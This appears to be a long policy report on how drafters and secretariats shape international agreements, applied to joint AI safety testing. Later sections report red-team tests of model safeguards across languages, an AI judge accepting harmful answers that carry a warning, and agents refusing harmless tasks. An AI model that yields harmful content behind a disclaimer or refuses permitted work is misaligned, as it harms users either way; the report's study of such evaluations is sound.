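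Some bodies make a text easier to accept than to change. *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (Tsebelis, 1994) describes one such procedure, used by the European Community at the time. If the European Commission backed a proposal from the Parliament, national ministers could accept it by qualified majority but needed unanimity to modify it. Suppose any two of the same three governments can accept a draft, but all three must agree to amend it. The drafter should propose 7. The governments at 5 and 7 prefer that to the fallback, and the government at 7 will veto any change. Proposing 8 would gain nothing, since all three prefer 7 and could agree to amend the draft. If two governments could also amend the draft, the result would be 5.

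Moser (1996), in *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, objected that Tsebelis had analysed the procedure incompletely or got its decision rules wrong, and that a more accurate model changed the results considerably. An AI drafting body's power can also depend on details of procedure, so predicting it is risky without knowing the rules. The UN Panel, for one, doesn't appear to have published its rules.

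A rival draft helps governments in the same way as a better fallback. If a second institute offers the pivotal government a finished text at 4, the first drafter has to offer something that government likes better, and can get no more than 6. If the two drafters want opposite things and keep revising to win that government's support, they end up at 5. But a rival helps only if it wants something different from the first drafter. A second drafter whose ideal is 8 has no reason to respond to a draft at 8 with a lower one, and one whose ideal is 7 will bring the result down only to 7. Two institutes with similar staff and funders could therefore each write a draft without competing much. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to be the setter would remove all of the setter's power or only some.

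### Where the model breaks down

Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the theory "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The numbers above are based on four assumptions: governments disagree only about strictness, they vote once, the drafter knows what the governments want, and nobody can change the fallback.

With several issues and repeated votes, a drafter may do far better than 8. Suppose three governments, A, B and C, each have 30 days a year on a shared computer for testing, and the secretariat wants all 90 days for a project of its own. Each proposal needs two of the three governments' votes. The secretariat first proposes to take C's days. A and B lose nothing, so they agree, perhaps in return for a small favour. It then proposes to take B's days, and A and C agree because neither loses anything by it. Finally, it proposes to take A's days, and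 B and C agree for the same reason.

Governments may not be able to stop this at the first vote, even if they look ahead. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved that, under fairly broad conditions, a setter who can make one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even when voters are sophisticated and she can't commit herself to later proposals. The result requires a property of preferences that they call manipulability, which holds in rich policy spaces, including problems of distribution like this one. A unanimity rule would have saved the computer time, because C would have refused at the start. A secretariat could use the same tactic on threat lists by bringing a revised list to every session and dropping a threat that only one government cares about, then another.

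Uncertainty about what governments want has the opposite effect. Suppose the drafter thinks the pivotal government's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 5. Proposing 8 is then risky, because a government at 5 would accept it, but a government at 4 would reject anything above 6 and the result would fall back to 2. On average, the outcome would be four points from the drafter's ideal of 9. A draft at 6 passes either way and is three points away, so the drafter proposes 6. Governments therefore gain from keeping the drafter uncertain about their preferences, which is difficult if the secretariat that writes the draft also sits in on their private consultations. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) studies a related problem, in which officials don't know who will turn out to vote.

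The assumption of a fixed fallback fits AI testing least well. In the American referendums, the law set the fallback and officials couldn't change it. By contrast, a developer can offer or withdraw model access, and a government can pass a law or block another country's institute from getting access, as the United States did to Britain's. Fallbacks also differ between countries. If talks fail, EU members still have the AI Act, so they can hold out longer than a country with no AI law of its own.

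A developer that helps to write the draft and also controls access can influence both the proposal and the fallback if it is rejected. In the earlier example, the drafter's ideal was 1, but it could get nothing better than the fallback of 2. If the drafter can threaten to end voluntary testing, the fallback drops to 0, and the government will accept a test at 1 as an improvement.

### What only the drafter knows

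In the setter model, governments can see exactly where a draft lies on the line. A real minister often can't tell how hard the tasks are, so a test that looks like a 5 to her may be a 3.

The minister could ask the drafter, but the answer is only useful if she can believe it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this problem for an expert advising a decision-maker who can't check the advice and has slightly different aims. Suppose an AI model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The minister wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, and the expert wants them one point stricter. If the minister believed the expert's numbers, the expert would add a point to each. She would learn to subtract it, the expert would exaggerate more, and soon the numbers would mean nothing.

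Vaguer statements can still be credible. In this example, the most the expert can convey is whether the danger is above or below 3. The minister responds to "low" with a strictness of 1.5 and to "high" with 6.5, the middle of each range. An expert who knows that the danger is exactly 3 wants a strictness of 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the expert prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 3 and "high" when it is above 3. The lost information hurts both sides, because the minister sets the same rules for a model whose danger is 4 as for one whose danger is 9. If the expert wanted rules 2.5 points stricter or more, the minister could believe nothing the expert said and would choose 5 every time.

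This suggests that governments should choose drafters whose aims are close to their own, even when a more biased candidate knows more. They shouldn't necessarily rewrite what the drafters produce, though. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to committees of the US Congress in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987). Committee members have less reason to put effort into finding out how a policy will work if the full chamber is going to rewrite their bill. As long as the committee's aims aren't too far from its own, a legislature can do better by limiting its right to amend, because it gets better information in return for accepting some bias.

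The 5 that governments get from free amendment may therefore be worth less than it looks. The people who build the test may stop spending months checking whether its tasks predict real attacks if governments routinely overrule them. This is a bigger problem for scoring rules than for threat lists, because politicians can reasonably decide which dangers worry them most but are badly placed to judge whether one success in ten tries should count as a solution.

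Governments that can't judge a draft can look for someone they trust to vouch for it. Lupia (1992) modeled voters who know the status quo better than a ballot proposal and are unsure what its proposer wants, and he included credible endorsements. A minister who doesn't understand a scoring rule can still notice that an institute known for criticizing lax tests has approved it. The endorsement helps only if the institute has worked through the annexes and doesn't need the drafter's goodwill.

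### A single text to negotiate from

Sometimes governments start with many drafts and ask one person to merge them. The best-known case is the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which had to settle who controlled coastal waters, shipping straits and minerals on the ocean floor. Six weeks of deadlock in Geneva in 1975 led delegations to hand the job to the chairmen of the conference's three committees, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. On 18 April, the conference asked each chairman to write an "informal single negotiating text" on his committee's subjects, as a United Nations document records.

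Stevenson and Oxman, who had both represented the United States at the conference, report in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (1975) that the chairmen handed out their texts on the last day, so nobody debated them. The texts were not binding and were not presented as a consensus. Each gave a chairman's judgement of where the next round of talks should start.

A deadline then decided which version of the seabed mining rules became the starting point. Pinto, the chairman of the working group, had written a first draft that largely reflected the positions of developing countries. He revised it after intensive private consultations, but too late for the official text, so the revision circulated separately. The two versions differed on who could block decisions in the council of the new mining authority. The official text gave 6 of the 36 seats to countries with a large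 stake in mining or in the minerals, and required two-thirds plus one, or 25 votes, for important decisions. Pinto's revision gave nine seats to developed countries and required a three-quarters majority. If his council also had 36 members and all of them voted, those nine countries would have needed only one ally to block a decision, compared with six allies for the six countries in the official text.

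A single text has no formal authority, but it puts the burden on delegations that dislike an article, which have to propose a change and win others over. In the terms of the setter model, merging the drafts removes rival drafts and makes amendment harder. The drafting also stayed with the conference's officers. In June 1977 the conference asked its President and the chairmen of the three committees to combine all the parts into one document, according to the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10*.

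Stevenson and Oxman expected many provisions of the 1975 texts to appear in the final treaty. Even if they did, that wouldn't prove the chairmen put them there. The text on coastal waters drew on daily meetings of an informal group of legal experts from some 40 countries, work by developing countries, and a draft about straits by a group that Fiji and Britain chaired, so its author was partly recording agreements others had reached. Chairmen may also have less freedom on the questions governments care about most. *Issue Salience and Controversy* (2015), whose four UN case studies include the seabed mining talks, starts from the hypothesis that governments watch a chair more closely when an issue is both important and divisive.

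If that is right, governments negotiating about AI will closely watch any clause on which companies must be tested, and pay less attention to the annex on scoring. If the Paris Declaration's common framework includes a list of threats, whoever merges the national lists will decide whether, say, loss of control over AI agents gets its own heading or shares one with software faults. A government that objects will have to persuade the others to change the list.

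### First numbers as anchors

A first draft may also affect what governments think is reasonable through what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25 per cent, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, finds that the estimates of people who saw high and low anchors differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect remains large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

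Opening offers can work in the same way. *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, had business students bargain over prices, including the price of a pharmaceutical plant. Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006), lists correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between anchor and outcome for negotiators in those experiments who had extra information about their own or their opponent's position. Those samples had only 16 to 20 members. Across all 16 articles in the meta-analysis the correlation was 0.497, so the anchor accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Orr and Guthrie translate this as roughly fifty cents on the final price for each extra dollar in the opening offer, which is right only if opening offers and final prices vary by similar amounts.

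Two other results matter more for diplomacy. The correlation fell to 0.38 when negotiators knew something about the other side's position, and to 0.37 when they had professional experience. Few of the studies tested experienced negotiators, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the reduction is plausible but not well established.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) covers much more evidence, with 374 effects from 90 studies and over 16,000 participants. It reports a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the final agreement. Simply going first brought an advantage of 0.42 standard deviations, but this shrank to about zero under two of the corrections for publication bias. The correlation with the size of the offer held up better. For a drafter, this would mean that how far the draft goes matters more than being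 first.

Ambitious first offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied. Their overall effect on agreements was weaker when people negotiated over three or more issues (0.71 standard deviations) than over one (1.17). An informed party may even do better to wait. In experiments reported in *When your anchor sinks your boat*, one side had perfect background information and the other had none, and each side did better when the other made the first offer. A secretariat that knows much more than the governments could reveal what it knows through its draft.

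None of this evidence is close to a test of diplomacy. All but 8 of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected come from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and all but 17 come from one-off encounters. Most of the studies are about prices. Diplomats negotiate in teams, under instructions, over months, with people they will meet again, and much of what they argue about is wording.

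Research on anchoring is therefore weak evidence about how threat lists or scoring rules get written. It is more relevant to thresholds, which are single numbers. Ministers can't check a proposed threshold against known figures, the way a used-car buyer can check an absurd price against what similar cars cost. If the first draft requires a safe model to fail 50 per cent of cyberattack tasks, governments may argue about 40 and 60 and never consider 10.

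## What the record shows about the influence of secretariats and drafters

Bargaining experiments are a poor guide to diplomacy, so this section looks at the record of secretariats, which have drafted treaties, decisions and reports for governments for decades. In *Studying the role and influence of international environmental bureaucracies*, Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) recall a 1971 complaint that scholars studied international organisations simply because "they are there". Systematic research on these organisations as political actors in their own right began only in the late 1990s.

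Nobody can rerun a negotiation without its secretariat, so researchers measure influence indirectly. Some record who took part when governments designed an organisation. Others trace an idea back to the paper where it first appeared, map who exchanges information with whom, or measure how much of a draft survives in the final text. The best data are on participation, which is easier to observe than influence.

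### Designing new organisations

In *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Johnson examines the origins of 180 intergovernmental organisations chosen at random from a yearbook. Before 1945 governments designed such bodies alone. Staff of existing organisations helped to create about 40 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1949, between 55 and 80 per cent of those founded since the 1950s, and 65 per cent of the whole sample.

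The phrase "helped to create" covers different levels of involvement. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, studied how much freedom governments gave international staff. In the 2012 manuscript of that article, governments worked alone in about 65 of the 180 cases. Staff only provided services for the negotiations in about 80, and had real input into the design in about 35, fewer than one in five. The last figure may be too low, because the researchers put an organisation in the middle group whenever their sources showed that staff took part but not how deeply. Even so, for most of the 65 per cent of organisations that staff helped to create, the data show only that staff supported the talks.

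On this account, governments involve staff in design mainly because they need people who know how to run such a body. Governments alone designed 64 per cent of the 39 organisations that needed the least expertise and 23 per cent of the 39 that needed the most. However, real staff input was no more common in the most technical organisations (8 of 39) than in ordinary ones (about 25 of 100), so the main contrast is between discussion forums, which needed the least expertise, and all the other organisations. The sorting was also crude because it relied on keywords. An organisation counted as highly technical if its name or description contained "measurement" or "science", so the International Network, which has both words in its name, would qualify on its name alone.

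Johnson also examined four formal means by which governments control organisations: money, oversight meetings, vetoes and the right to fill the delegates' seats. These controls tended to be weaker the more the staff had set the agenda when the organisation was designed. *Are states losing control to IOs?*, Busby's (2015) review of her book, cites one of the larger effects. If staff designed an organisation with little or no input from governments, the likelihood that governments met at least once a year to oversee it fell by 46 percentage points.

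That figure describes an extreme case, since few organisations in the sample had so little government input. Indifference could also explain the pattern, because governments that don't much care about an organisation may both leave its design to staff and hold few meetings. Johnson used statistical controls and compared similar organisations to address this, which helps, but a yearbook doesn't record how much a government cared.

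Busby doubts that governments are losing control, because they can cut an organisation's funding, turn to other organisations or replace its leaders, regardless of its charter. His example is the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board gives civil society, companies and developing countries a larger role than most boards do. In 2011 the Fund's own audits found that recipients had diverted modest sums. Under pressure from the United States, the board then imposed a new general manager on the executive director, who resigned.

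The case histories are more informative than the averages because they record what each side wanted. Johnson's main case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 1985, staff at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set out to create an international institution on climate change, which the United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization held conferences, lobbied Washington and launched an advisory group on greenhouse gases without waiting for governments. The Reagan administration could boycott or replace that group, but it could no longer keep the subject inside national agencies, so the staff had changed what the setter model calls the fallback. By 1987 the administration was proposing a panel of its own, and it compromised with the two UN agencies on the design.

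In the early 1990s, rich donor countries were tired of paying for six UN agencies' separate AIDS programmes and demanded a single body, which became UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS. All six agencies condemned the idea, but the donors asked them to design the new body because nobody else had the expertise or the field operations. The agencies gave themselves permanent seats on its board, broke with UN custom by reserving five seats for civil society groups, and made governments rotate through 22 others.

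UNEP staff were less successful in the Caribbean, where they wanted more than the most powerful government did. They drafted a plan with over 60 projects against marine pollution, and 23 of the region's 27 states adopted a modified version in early 1981. The new Reagan administration then proposed to end American contributions, about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, but eventually reduced them instead. UNEP kept its place in the talks, but governments vetted its suggestions closely, and the 1983 convention contained none of the specific targets and standards its staff had wanted.

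Johnson and Urpelainen explain the difference with a principal-agent model. Officials who are eager for a new body will work on it anyway, so governments needn't offer them much freedom. But officials who stand to lose by it may do the job badly unless governments let them shape the result. A national AI institute would have this kind of stake if it were helping to design an international agency that would take over its testing. Governments might have to give the institute a generous role in the agency, even knowing that it would have preferred no agency at all.

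### Shaping what an organisation does

A secretariat can influence an organisation or conference through the order of discussion and the papers it prepares. Michael Manulak's *Leading by Design* (2017) examines such informal influence in the preparation of the 1972 UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm. Maurice Strong, a Canadian businessman turned official, ran the conference secretariat. Many developing countries suspected that environmental rules would hold back their growth. In 1971 Strong convened experts at Founex in Switzerland, and their report treated poverty as an environmental problem, which gave those countries a reason to take part. He also wanted governments to agree on what work was needed before they argued about which institution should do it. The General Assembly created UNEP at the end of 1972, with Strong as its first head.

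We can't learn much about the average secretariat from one gifted organiser. *Managers of Global Change* (edited by Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) collects comparable case studies of nine environmental bureaucracies. Its framework chapter, *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies*, separates the kind of influence a bureaucracy may have from the factors that may explain it. That influence can be cognitive (changing what people know or believe about a problem), normative (shaping the rules that governments negotiate) or executive (helping countries carry out those rules).

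The secretariats' influence varied a good deal, even between two based in Bonn. The secretariat of the desertification convention was pivotal in creating a permanent committee to review how countries implemented the treaty, although most donor countries didn't want one. The climate convention's secretariat was in what the researchers called a straitjacket, because governments had forbidden it to take the initiative and its staff had learned not to try. Size didn't explain the differences in influence among the nine secretariats, and the tiny secretariat of the ozone treaties was powerful. Jörgens and colleagues report that leadership and staff attitudes mattered a lot. This is plausible but hard to test with nine cases, because researchers usually judge whether a leader was effective by the results.

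The biodiversity secretariat's work most closely resembles that of an AI drafting body. The secretariat traditionally wrote the draft decisions for the treaty's governing conference. Governments usually amended or rewrote its drafts on highly contested subjects, but they often adopted its more technical proposals with only minor changes. If AI testing followed the same pattern, governments would leave an annex on scoring largely as its drafters wrote it.

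Governments relied on one document from the same secretariat for years. Sikina Jinnah, whose *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014) studies treaty secretariats, looked at how the biodiversity treaty deals with other treaties that cover some of the same ground. Jörgens and colleagues quote her finding that "nearly all tools" the governing conference used for this purpose go back to one document that the secretariat produced in 1995. Governments may have kept choosing from the secretariat's options partly because the options were good.

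### Counting connections and counting words

Case studies depend on the researcher's judgement about who influenced whom. Network studies are meant to reduce that dependence by counting links between organisations. One group used Twitter data from the climate negotiations between 2009 and 2014 and found that the climate secretariat was central to discussions about education. A later study, based on a large survey and 33 interviews, placed the secretariat among the five most central organisations in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement of 2015, with strong links to governments and many other groups.

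A central organisation can pass information between parties that don't talk to each other, and perhaps choose what to pass on. In American health policy, researchers found that organisations in such positions tended to have more influence. But a central organisation may only relay messages. Jörgens and colleagues, who helped to develop these methods, say that descriptive network analysis measures only potential influence. Finding out whether a secretariat uses its position requires interviews, direct observation or more elaborate statistics.

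*Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (2017), by James Cross and Henrik Hermansson, uses a text-reuse method to measure how much wording from the European Commission's proposals carried over into the laws that followed. Because a computer can make this comparison for many laws, the method avoids a weakness of case studies, which tend to cover negotiations where something interesting happened.

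Counting how many of a drafter's words survive can misjudge its influence. If governments change "shall" to "may" in "Developers shall give evaluators access to model weights", seven of the eight words survive but the obligation is gone. Lawyers can also rewrite a whole page without changing its meaning. The Commission is also an unusual drafter, since it alone can formally propose most EU laws. A secretariat that only drafts text for an informal network has much less protection against a rival text.

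### How the climate panel drafts and approves a report

The IPCC makes it easier to see where a drafter's influence begins and ends, because governments and scientists take turns with the text.

Governments control the start of the process. Along with observer organisations, such as research bodies and campaign groups, they nominate experts for a scoping meeting. The experts write an outline with chapter titles and lists of topics, and the Panel, which consists of the member governments, amends and adopts it. Authors have some freedom in how they treat a topic, but a question that isn't in the outline is unlikely to get a chapter.

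Governments have less control over the choice of authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, but a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects the authors, so a government can't insist on its nominee. Johnson notes that officials had a larger role in the early years. After five years, the first chair persuaded governments to let scientists replace officials in all the working groups, including the American-led one on policy responses.

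Each working group has a technical support unit, a small office that organises authors' meetings, manages drafts and tracks review comments. The home government of one of the group's co-chairs usually pays for it. For the 2014 report on mitigation (ways to cut emissions), the unit was based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and had German funding. The institute's chief economist, Ottmar Edenhofer, was one of the co-chairs. Britain's AISI had a similar role when it supplied the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Such a unit doesn't write the findings, but it could affect them through smaller decisions, such as how much time authors get to answer a difficult comment or which disagreements reach the co-chairs.

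The authors then write several drafts. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second, together with an early version of the summary for policymakers. The authors have to respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they do. Governments comment once more on the summary before the approval session.

At that session, delegates review the summary line by line and decide by consensus, so a determined government can hold up a sentence. The authors attend and can object to wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and, as Busby points out, have less say over them.

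The authors' right to object can be effective. Johnson describes how the Clinton administration, which wanted action on climate change, tried to limit a summary to the upper half of the range of predicted warming. The scientists resisted, and the summary kept the full range. They could point to the chapters, where anyone could look up the lower half. Authors can less easily use the chapters to contest a deletion, because a summary has to leave most things out anyway.

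### The Berlin session of 2014

Governments cut heavily from the draft summary of the mitigation report when they met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve it. They removed figures that showed emissions by country income group, along with the accompanying text. Much of the recent growth in emissions had come from fast-industrialising countries, which had lighter duties under the 1992 climate convention. Negotiators were due to finish a new agreement in Paris in December 2015, and several governments feared that the income groups would suggest a new way to divide the burden.

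Delegates also cut almost three-quarters of the text on international cooperation, Robert Stavins complained in an open letter to the co-chairs. Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped to lead the chapter on which the text was based. He said that delegates could agree only on wording that nobody objected to. He thought government representatives had a conflict of interest, because many of them also negotiated at the climate talks.

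Scientists who took part in the report disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Victor and two colleagues argued in *Science* that the Panel needed better ways to handle politically sensitive findings such as the country categories. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash and two others stressed that the choice of categories itself has political implications. The second point has some force. Charts of emissions by income group, emissions per person and emissions since 1850 can all be accurate and still suggest that different countries are to blame. An AI test report would likewise give different impressions depending on whether it grouped models by developer, by country of origin or by whether anyone can download them.

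Even so, Berlin is strong evidence against the view that whoever writes the draft decides the outcome. The authors had worked on the report for several years, had their own support unit and controlled the text until the last week, yet they still lost the figures, though only from the summary. The income groups and the material on cooperation stayed in the longer report, where researchers could cite them and journalists could ask why the summary left them out. How much that helps depends on who reads the longer report, and ministers mostly don't.

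### Influence or obedience

Berlin was unusual partly because the draft contained figures that governments would not accept. A more cautious drafter would have left them out, and the draft would then have passed almost unchanged. Sceptics of secretariat influence argue more generally that drafters learn what powerful governments will tolerate and write accordingly, so a draft that passes unchanged may show only that its author was obedient. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions.

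In the setter model, the survival of a draft's wording can be a very poor measure of the drafter's influence. Suppose again that a pivotal government wants a strictness of 5 and the drafter wants 9. If the government can amend freely, the drafter may as well propose 5. If it can't amend and the fallback is 2, the drafter proposes 8. The draft survives intact in both cases, but only in the second does the drafter move the result away from the government's preference, by three points.

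Researchers who rely on the official record can also underestimate a secretariat's influence. Jörgens and colleagues note that secretariats often hide their preferences or present them as somebody else's. If a secretariat persuades a friendly delegation to propose its idea, the minutes will record it as the delegation's.

To show whether drafters influenced a result or just obeyed governments, a study needs evidence of what the drafters and the main governments each wanted before the draft circulated. If their positions differed and the result ended up closer to the drafters' position, obedience is a poor explanation. Few of the studies meet that standard.

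| Evidence | What it shows | Can it tell influence from obedience? |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's sample of 180 organisations | Staff often took part; formal controls were weaker where they set the agenda | Not alone, since governments may have cared less from the start |
| Johnson's history of the IPCC's creation | Washington opposed a panel in 1985 and proposed one by 1987 | Largely, because both positions were known beforehand |
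| UNAIDS | Agencies opposed the new body but designed its board | Partly; donors got the body and agencies got the seats |
| Desertification committee | The secretariat was pivotal in creating it against most donors' wishes | For the donors, yes; other governments may have wanted it anyway |
| Biodiversity drafts and the 1995 document | Technical drafts passed with few changes; one document supplied later tools | No, without evidence that governments would have chosen differently |
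| Network studies | The climate secretariat was well connected | No |
| Text reuse | How much wording carried over into law | No |
| Berlin | Governments deleted what the authors had included | Yes; the authors had not simply obeyed, and they lost |

The best evidence comes from a handful of histories, which researchers chose partly because the staff did something remarkable. Johnson concedes that the IPCC case is distinctive, since officials don't usually launch a provocative advisory group to force a superpower to act. Archival work like Manulak's can reveal more than most because private letters and early drafts may record what an official wanted before he adjusted it for governments. But researchers must wait decades for archives to open, and they depend on someone having kept the early drafts.

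Newer research tries to find patterns across more cases. Bauer et al. (2022) compared the secretariats of four UN agencies (food, labour, health and education), using a method that looks for combinations of conditions under which influence does or doesn't occur. Ege et al. (2022) warn that their own findings may not hold for other organisations. Bauer et al. (2024) write that the degree of secretariats' influence and the precise conditions for it are still "vividly debated". Mumford similarly writes in *The Power of Bureaucratic Experts* that it is well established that staff take part in designing new organisations, but much less evident how critical a difference they make.

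The objection that drafters simply anticipate what governments will accept is strong against the statistics, but it is a weaker reason to ignore drafters. Governments rarely want one exact text. If ten governments would accept any of five scoring rules, a drafter who follows their wishes still has to choose one, and ministers may never see the other four.

### When drafters had the most influence

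Jinnah argues that secretariats have the most influence when states' preferences are weakly formed and nobody else can easily do the secretariat's job. Internet governance fit this description when it was new. Jörgens and colleagues cite a study in which UNESCO's secretariat came up with the idea of "internet universality" and the OECD's secretariat pushed the discussion towards data protection. Governments adopted ideas that were new to many of them.

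Expertise gives a secretariat influence only if it is hard to replace. Johnson and Urpelainen's model implies that governments can pick the friendliest of several bureaucracies that know the same things, but that all of them can bargain if each holds a different part of the knowledge, as the six AIDS agencies did. Britain's influence as coordinator of the International Network therefore depends on what the other institutes could write without it. Any competent institute can draft a reporting template, but only one that has had early access to several developers' models can describe from experience how the tests go wrong.

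Secretariats also have more influence when governments are divided and deal with them separately, because they can then side with some members against others. They have less when a small group of capable governments knows what it wants. In the late 1980s, a few rich democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering, basing it on practices the US Treasury had already developed. Existing organisations such as Interpol and the International Monetary Fund had essentially no role in designing it, and governments kept tight formal control. The International Network is closer to that model. It has ten members, most of them rich, and several have their own testing staff. The UN Panel is closer to the usual pattern of secretariat influence. It serves 193 governments, few of which have experts on frontier models, and UN agencies screened its members and supply its staff.

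Drafters have less influence when governments are paying attention. Johnson expects her argument to hold less well for "high politics", the matters that governments connect with their security or survival, and she puts only 13 per cent of organisations in that group. It is hard to say whether AI evaluation belongs there. Testing whether a model can break into a power grid is plainly about security, but deciding how many tries the model gets seems like a technical matter. After accidents like July's break-in at Hugging Face, governments may start to want a say in more of these technical choices.

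The climate secretariat's later history suggests that even a tightly controlled secretariat can gain influence when governments are deadlocked. Governments had restricted it because they cared a great deal about climate change. In 2009 they failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen, and years of stalemate followed. The secretariat began to work with cities, companies and campaign groups that supported its aims, and governments allowed it. Governments that can't agree on a new institution for AI may likewise leave more and more to the offices that are already drafting.

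## Who designs and runs the tests in joint exercises

The institutes in the International Network write guidance for governments and have tested AI models together three times. Their reports on those tests are the best record so far of how governments divide the work of joint testing.

### Three joint tests

The first joint exercise was a trial run before the Network's founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. They knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They were using Llama only to learn how to test together.

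*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, yet Singapore got a score of 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams found that their software extracted answers from the model's text differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

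The reading scores differed because the institutes chose different instructions for the model. The American institute told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a joint regime had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

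The second exercise, in February 2025, had two parts. Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages on its own testing software, Moonshot. It also wrote the guide that human reviewers used to judge the answers. The prompts came from existing collections, and members translated them and reviewed the answers in languages their staff knew. Britain ran the cybersecurity tests on its own software, Inspect. One set of test tasks, or benchmark, was an internal French one.

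Another AI model also judged every answer in the language strand. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that this judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). The most common disagreement arose when a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, had translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the misuse prompts invalid.

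The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. The United States didn't take part. The two agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the fraud and leak tasks on average, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

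Those pass rates depend on what the testers counted as safe. An agent asked to commit fraud passed only if it refused outright. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, and in one group of tasks so did being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate can therefore reflect unsafe behaviour, an inability to do the tasks, or both.

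| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK (cyber) |
| Source of tasks | Public benchmarks | Existing collections; a French internal benchmark | Mostly public collections; ten new fraud tasks from Kenya |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and UK; repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia (cyber); variations by France and South Korea |
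| Scoring of safety tasks | None in this exercise | One AI judge and members' reviewers | Two AI judges and members' reviewers |

There seems to have been no fourth exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's meeting in Seoul, promises more guidance on agents but announces no new test. The latest joint test therefore predates the break-in at Hugging Face by a year.

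### Writing the tasks and running the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what members gain by taking part. Robert Trager, one of its authors, also co-wrote three of the proposals for international bodies discussed earlier. The paper distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which method to use and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and model access on which a test depends.

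In a joint exercise, one institute can write tasks while another sets the rules for judging them. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten of the roughly 156 tasks in each language and built simulated tools to go with them. These tasks covered fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on Moonshot and supplied the guide for judging them, so Kenya had much less say over what counted as falling for a scam.

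The researchers coded every member's role in each exercise, which gave 29 records, since the United States missed the third. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran models. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Kenya's role grew from reviewing and analysing answers in Kiswahili in February to writing tasks in July. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed substantially to the design in July without leading, and all three ran models.

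Canada is rich but had much the same role as Kenya, so wealth alone doesn't explain which countries ran the tests and which did the paperwork. The developers weren't the obstacle either, at least in February, when both models were available to download. A lack of computing power may have been. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but they found no public record that it has computing power set aside for testing.

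The researchers also point out that automated scoring in July was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. They see a pattern in which scoring tools work worst for the participants who have least control over them, although they say the records can't show that one caused the other.

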